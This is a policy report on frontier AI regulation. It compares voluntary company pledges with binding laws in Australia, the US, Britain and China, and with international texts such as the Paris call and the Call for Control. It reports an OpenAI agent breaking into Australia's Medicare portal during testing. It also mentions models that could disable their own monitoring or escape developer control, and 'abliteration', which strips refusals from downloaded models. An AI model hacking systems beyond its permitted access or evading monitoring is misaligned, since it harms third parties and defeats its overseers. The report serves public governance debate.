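| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents during tests |
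| OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| One agency had OpenAI's email, but the Prime Minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | Nine days | A dedicated government contact for AI incidents |

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check the inbox once a day and found the email about 36 hours later. OpenAI said the delay between discovering the breach and reporting it was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

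On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate after all. To operate in Australia, frontier companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the breach. One was to consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by models they develop, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

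Of the measures in this plan, a reporting deadline follows most clearly from the Medicare case, but it would have shortened only the middle stage of the delay. How much a deadline shortens the next delay depends on what companies must report. Officials rated the Medicare breach as low impact, so a rule limited to serious harm might have missed it, and California's might well have. The official review therefore recommended considering reports of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as well as cyber incidents.

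Companies may also report less candidly if regulators can use their reports to punish them. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee, which finished its inquiry at the end of November, recommended "limited-use protections". Regulators could not use the information in a company's compulsory report to penalise it, but they could investigate independently and punish what they found. The committee also wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers, the phrase Altman used for OpenAI's own programme. It suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The government has not yet adopted either idea.

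The planned law differs from the 2024 guardrails in whom it covers. The guardrails covered developers and users of AI in high-risk settings, which could include an ordinary employer or hospital. The new duties apply to frontier companies, and Piper Alderman notes that most Australian organisations will fall outside them. The law will therefore probably not apply to a business that adopted the voluntary standard in 2024 to prepare for legislation. The government expects to introduce its bill in 2027 and has not yet set the penalties.

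### Duties that governments revoked or never introduced

Voluntary commitments became binding fastest in the United States, but the rules did not last. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, protection of model weights and red-team test results. Companies had promised in July to run such tests and protect their weights.

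President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. An executive order can create duties within weeks, but the next president can revoke it in a day. The order still influenced later laws because, as CSIS points out, its computation threshold became the usual starting point for state bills.

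In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would legislate to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), media reports at the time indicated that the bill would make the companies' existing voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a more independent public body. By the autumn of 2026 the government had not introduced the bill.

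The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that had consulted industry, academics and civil society, supported making the commitments binding but warned that not all of them would translate easily into law. One example is the Seoul promise to stop if risks become "intolerable". Each company can define that word for itself in a pledge, but under a statute a regulator or court would need to be able to rule that a company had got it wrong, so Parliament would have to set a limit or give someone the power to set one. The think tank suggested leaving such details to expert bodies and changing them as the science improved. This is sensible but requires a regulator, and its paper recorded disagreement about whether Britain needed a new one soon.

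### The dispute over a federal law

The Trump administration wants a single, light federal law to replace state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal law. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so California's rules remain in force until Congress passes a law that replaces them or a court strikes them down.

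The administration has also used its own binding powers when it was concerned about a model. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Anthropic has offered Congress a draft that falls between the state laws and the stricter S.B. 1047. The company's June 2026 policy framework, on which the draft is based, would cover only developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents, according to Baker Botts. Unlike S.B. 53, the draft would let a federal judge stop a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or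 seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Only the Commerce Department could ask the judge to act, and the draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model. This would give developers some protection from sudden or politically motivated orders. But it would also leave the public dependent on one department, whose head the president can dismiss at any time.

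Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Supporters of a single national rule are right that writing three similar reports on three different timetables adds cost and does little for safety. But Congress could replace working state laws with something weaker and then fail to update it. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act moved towards such a minimum in November. CSIS prefers to treat the state laws as trials and build the federal law from what works. That would take time, as New York's law has not yet taken effect and California's has been in force for less than a year.

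### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

The American states provide the best evidence that pledges help produce workable laws. By 2025 the leading developers already had safety frameworks, so legislators could see what one looked like and require it without inventing a new procedure. S.B. 1047, which failed, included requirements that companies had not agreed to, such as full shutdown. S.B. 53 passed with a leading developer's support, and it mostly required things companies had already agreed to do.

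It is less clear that the pledges caused the laws. CSIS thinks the frameworks resemble one another because the same small group of companies, academics and campaigners helped shape them all. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported S.B. 1047 and then led one of the EU Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair for the Code and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. These people might have given legislators much the same advice even without the Seoul commitments.

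Copying existing practice also limits what the law can achieve. Neither California nor New York made the Seoul promise to stop in the extreme case a general duty. In both states, the promise binds a developer only while the developer chooses to keep it in its framework.

The argument that voluntary pledges delay legislation rests mainly on Britain and the US federal government. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and said it would legislate, but more than two years later it still relies on companies' consent. The White House considered a form of government review after the release of Mythos, then settled for voluntary testing. In both countries, the government could cite a voluntary arrangement while it did not legislate.

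But a government may have other reasons not to legislate. The Trump administration opposed most AI regulation long before it had a voluntary accord of its own. Australia's government said in 2025 that existing laws were good enough, and did not claim that the voluntary standard had made new ones unnecessary. Showing that pledges caused a delay would require evidence that legislators had been ready to act and held back because of the pledges. The public record in these cases contains little such evidence.

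Pledges seem to have influenced the content of laws more than their timing. The Australian government reversed its position after an accident, although companies had already been making promises for three years. The EU's duties took effect on a date that legislators had written into the AI Act before anyone drafted the Code. A government that wants a voluntary text to lead to law could likewise fix the date in advance. Australia announced its voluntary standard as a step towards legislation but set no date, which made the legislation easy to put on hold. The Joint Commitment also sets no date for legislation.

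## Can countries agree on a common framework?

Countries have agreed several times on general aims for AI safety, and they are slowly developing shared ways to test models and report incidents. They have not agreed on how dangerous a model is allowed to be, and they have not given anyone the power to stop one. In autumn 2026, governments launched two more specific texts, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris call for AI safety and security. Neither the United States nor China had signed either one at launch.

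### Why national rules are not enough

A developer can train a model in California, run it in Ireland and sell it to a hospital in Kenya. If the model fails, the Kenyan government has to deal with the result, even though it had no say in how the developer tested the model. It can ban the model afterwards, but it can't send inspectors to California. A model can also harm a country that hasn't bought it. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

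Other countries also depend on American decisions about access. SecurityWeek reported that the US order blocking foreigners from Anthropic's newest models weighed on discussion of AI at the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up rules together.

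Competition is another reason for a common framework. A government that makes its developers wait may fear that foreign developers will overtake them, just as a careful company may lose customers to a faster one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

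Some campaigners go further, including the French Center for AI Safety (2025), which argued that only an international agreement could make AI safe because the technology crosses borders. This understates what a jurisdiction with a large market can do alone, since the EU's rules already apply to American companies that sell there. But the EU has little power over a developer that stays out of its market.

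### Why wide agreements tend to be vague

A text that every country must accept gets weaker as more countries join the talks, because any of them can object to a clause, and drafters then have to delete it or soften it until the objection is dropped. Suppose each country has a 5% chance of objecting to a particular clause, whatever the others do. The chance that none of *n* countries objects is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 70% for seven countries, 23% for 29 and 5% for 58.

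These numbers are invented, and real objections are not independent, because allies often object to the same things. But the February 2025 AI summit in Paris illustrates the problem. Fifty-eight countries backed its final statement, according to the Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. One of the statement's results on energy was that countries had discussed the subject and welcomed an observatory to study it (copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign even this mild text, with Britain citing its national interest.

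Drafters can avoid some of this by writing a firmer text first and then inviting countries to endorse it. Countries that object stay out instead of weakening the wording, but they may be the ones that matter most.

### From Bletchley to the Call for Control

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England on 1 November 2023. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and develop policies to deal with them, but accepted that national approaches could differ and did not promise to test models or pass laws.

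The declaration's follow-up has been more useful than its wording. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the summits that began at Bletchley aimed to strengthen the science of AI risk, give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and build cooperation on risks that cross borders. The first aim led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and the second to the commitments companies made in Seoul.

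The G7 had published a more detailed text, the Hiroshima code of conduct, two days before the Bletchley Declaration. The code lists 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. These include finding and reducing risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights. Most of these actions resemble the White House commitments of 2023. Like those commitments, the code contains no thresholds at which a company must hold back a model.

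The code has had a reporting procedure since February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. The common questions make the answers easier to compare than 20 separate safety frameworks. However, the OECD does not audit the answers, so a reader can learn that two companies use red-teaming but not which did it well.

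The Hiroshima code still has political support. In April 2026, Japan and France reaffirmed the importance of building international AI governance along its lines (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). More than 50 countries have joined a group that supports the process, but companies outside the G7 have made little use of the questionnaire.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. It started with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times noted that Britain, France, the United States and China were missing.

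The Call's wording is much firmer than Bletchley's. Its signatories want companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). They also want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. But the strictest demand applies to companies that did not sign, and most of the leading ones are based in two countries that did not sign either. Any signatory could pass a law making testing mandatory at home, though the Call sets no deadline for doing so.

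| Text | Who signed | Most concrete duties | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Study risks together; no duty to test or legislate | Further summits and the International AI Safety Report |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | The G7 governments; companies choose whether to report | 11 actions for developers, including testing and public reporting | Published answers to an OECD questionnaire, without an audit |
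| Call for Control (2026) | 22 leaders at launch | Asks companies for mandatory testing and governments for shared incident reports | Asks UN members to explore a new institution |
| Paris call (2026) | Nine governments and at least nine companies by 10 November | Companies disclose known risks and build ways to shut models down; governments open channels for whistleblowers | A planned shared repository and early-warning system, with no dates |

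### What signatories promised in Paris

Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies on 9 November 2026. Reports differ on who signed the resulting call, mainly because the list kept growing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society signatories. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

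Both lists include Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list. BetaKit reported that Google and Meta had not signed, and xAI and Nvidia appear on neither list. So only two of the six companies behind the Joint Commitment had joined the Paris call.

The companies' firmest promise is to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". Many frameworks neglect these stages, and the 2026 break-ins happened during testing. However, the signatories did not agree on when a company must use the mechanisms, so a developer could build one and still leave the model running after an alarm.

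Other promises have more qualifications. Companies promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, but they have to support independent evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company that already gives evaluators very little access could argue that it does not have to give them more. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this requires would depend on how demanding a country's standards are, and it would require almost nothing where there are none.

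The developers who signed promised even less about people removing a model's safeguards. They acknowledged the danger, including from "abliteration", which alters a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also acknowledged the importance of addressing the danger while keeping the benefits of open-weight models, but they did not promise any particular safeguard. A shutdown mechanism can't help with a downloaded model, because the developer does not control copies on other people's computers.

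### Early warnings and shared results

Under the early-warning proposal, governments and companies would warn each other of a danger before it spreads. Suppose a Canadian developer finds that its model has learned to switch off its own monitoring. The developer could warn the Canadian government, which could alert Japan and Britain, and developers there could check their own models for the same behaviour. The Paris call's signatories want to share information on serious cyber incidents, failures of control and "precursor signals", or signs that serious harm may follow.

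The countries have committed to early-warning systems in general but have not agreed how to set them up. They promise only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. A simple start would be a list of officials in each country who answer urgent AI warnings at any hour. Such a list would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

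The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods, risk assessments and results. Global News suggested that this could be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models. For example, a buyer could compare two models' results on the same cyber test instead of relying on press releases. But some tests have to stay private, or developers will train their models on the answers. Companies that decide for themselves which findings are sensitive may also withhold embarrassing ones.

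Critics object mainly to the lack of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the call's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

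This objection is strongest for independent evaluation, which can cost a company money and delay a launch. It is weaker for warnings about outside threats, because a company that tells others about a new attack can expect useful warnings in return. But a company may well keep quiet about its own mistakes unless a law requires it to report them.

### China's mixture of pledges and binding rules

China regulated public AI services before its companies made a collective safety pledge. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Officials can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, which no American agency can routinely do. But these rules do not cover research models that companies use only internally, so they would miss many of the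 dangers that worry other governments.

Technical standards set out how to pass the assessment. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, a company tests its service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. These requirements are more precise than anything in the four international texts. However, much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful answers, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking.

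China's national AI safety governance framework covers severe risks more directly. A state-backed standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version covers the risks that AI could help people make weapons and that humans could lose control of it, and recommends grading risks by severity. The framework is guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it, but the committee also writes standards that regulators use.

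Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and fund safety research. These promises resemble the White House commitments, but none matches the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds.

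Chinese companies did worse than others on the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three had published a safety framework by late 2025, while 12 of the other 17 signatories had. The five others that had not published one included IBM and Mistral. The Chinese companies had a local example in the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that had not signed in Seoul but published a framework in July 2025 with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological risks and other dangers.

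These differences make a single rulebook unlikely soon, because the Chinese government uses AI safety rules partly to control speech. Countries are more likely to agree on a narrower subject, such as how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Both governments have reason to fear that danger, and neither would have to accept the other's views on censorship.

### One theft, two sets of reporting rules

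Interoperability means that a company can use the same work to satisfy different countries' rules, even if the rules aren't identical. Suppose Northmoor, the imaginary developer from earlier, is based in California and sells its N4 model in France. It discovers that a thief has copied N4's weights. Forty days later, it learns that criminals have used the stolen copy in an attack on a hospital that killed a patient.

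| What Northmoor learns | EU Code of Practice | California's S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has copied the weights, and nobody is hurt | First report within five days | No report due, because nobody has died or been injured |
| The stolen copy has led to a death | Report within ten days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The difference in definitions is a larger problem than the difference in deadlines. Northmoor can meet both the five-day and 15-day deadlines by reporting within five days. But because the definitions differ, officials in Brussels could know about the theft for more than a month while officials in California, where the company is based, knew nothing, and an American hospital might have used that month to prepare.

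If countries shared a reporting form, Northmoor would have to describe the theft only once. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. California asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies for reporting and whether it involved internal use. One form could cover all of these. It could also help researchers count similar incidents in different countries.

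A common form would not settle whether or when Northmoor should send it, or who may read it. Governments would have to agree on those points separately, so the Paris call's aim of aligning how countries classify incidents may matter more than a common form. A country could also accept a report made to a trusted partner and receive a copy automatically. Companies would then need assurance that the government receiving the copy would protect their secrets as well as the first government does.

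### What ISO/IEC 42001 can and cannot solve

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, gives companies in different countries a common standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it decides who is responsible for its AI systems, assesses their risks, chooses controls, checks that the controls work and corrects those that do not. A certification body can then audit how the organisation does this. China has adopted the text as a national standard, so auditors can check companies in Shanghai and London against the same requirements.

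A customer abroad can therefore trust that a certified company has a working system for managing AI, without learning local terms. Regulators can also reuse some of the evidence, such as records of staff training or internal audits.

Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care certificates, the standard covers procedures and does not limit how much risk a company may accept. A certificate may cover only one product or department, so a buyer has to check what it covers. A standard of this kind also cannot give a country legal authority over a foreign developer.

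### Should the United Nations have a role?

The Call for Control's most ambitious request is that UN members explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency inspects nuclear sites in countries that have accepted its checks and can report violations to the UN Security Council.

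Supporters argue that a global danger needs a body in which every country has a voice, including the many without a frontier developer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea and warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". Inspections could also make restraint easier. If China and the United States could each confirm that the other's developers had paused a dangerous kind of training, neither would have to rely on the other's word.

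The Trump administration rejects this. On 22 September 2026, the day after the Call's launch, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses*). A White House science adviser had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier. One reasonable concern is that an international inspectorate would examine American secrets more than anyone else's, because most of the leading developers are American, and that rival governments would help to run it. But the Call asks countries only to explore an institution, and they could design one that protected trade secrets.

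The nuclear comparison also has technical limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but model weights are harder to track because people can copy them onto a drive. Large data centres are easier to find and might be better to inspect. Countries would also need a common measure of danger, and the Call does not specify which thresholds would bring states together. Even OpenAI and Google define their cyber thresholds differently.

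Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, welcomed the attempt to avert harm but warned that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that enforcement need not wait for a treaty, but it would do less for countries that have neither strong laws nor a large market.

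A middle position is to share technical methods and leave decisions to each government. The Paris call's signatories favour a larger role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that have tested models together. The United States was a founding member. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. Britain offered its AI Security Institute's expertise and intends to advance work on international standards around its G20 presidency in 2027, according to the UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

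Governments would give up very little under this approach, so it has the best chance of including the United States. It would also help prepare for a stronger body, which could not enforce a threshold that nobody knew how to measure. But governments could still respond differently to the same test result. If the British and Japanese institutes both found that N4 breaks into a well-defended network in 22% of attempts, one government might restrict the model while the other let its companies sell it.
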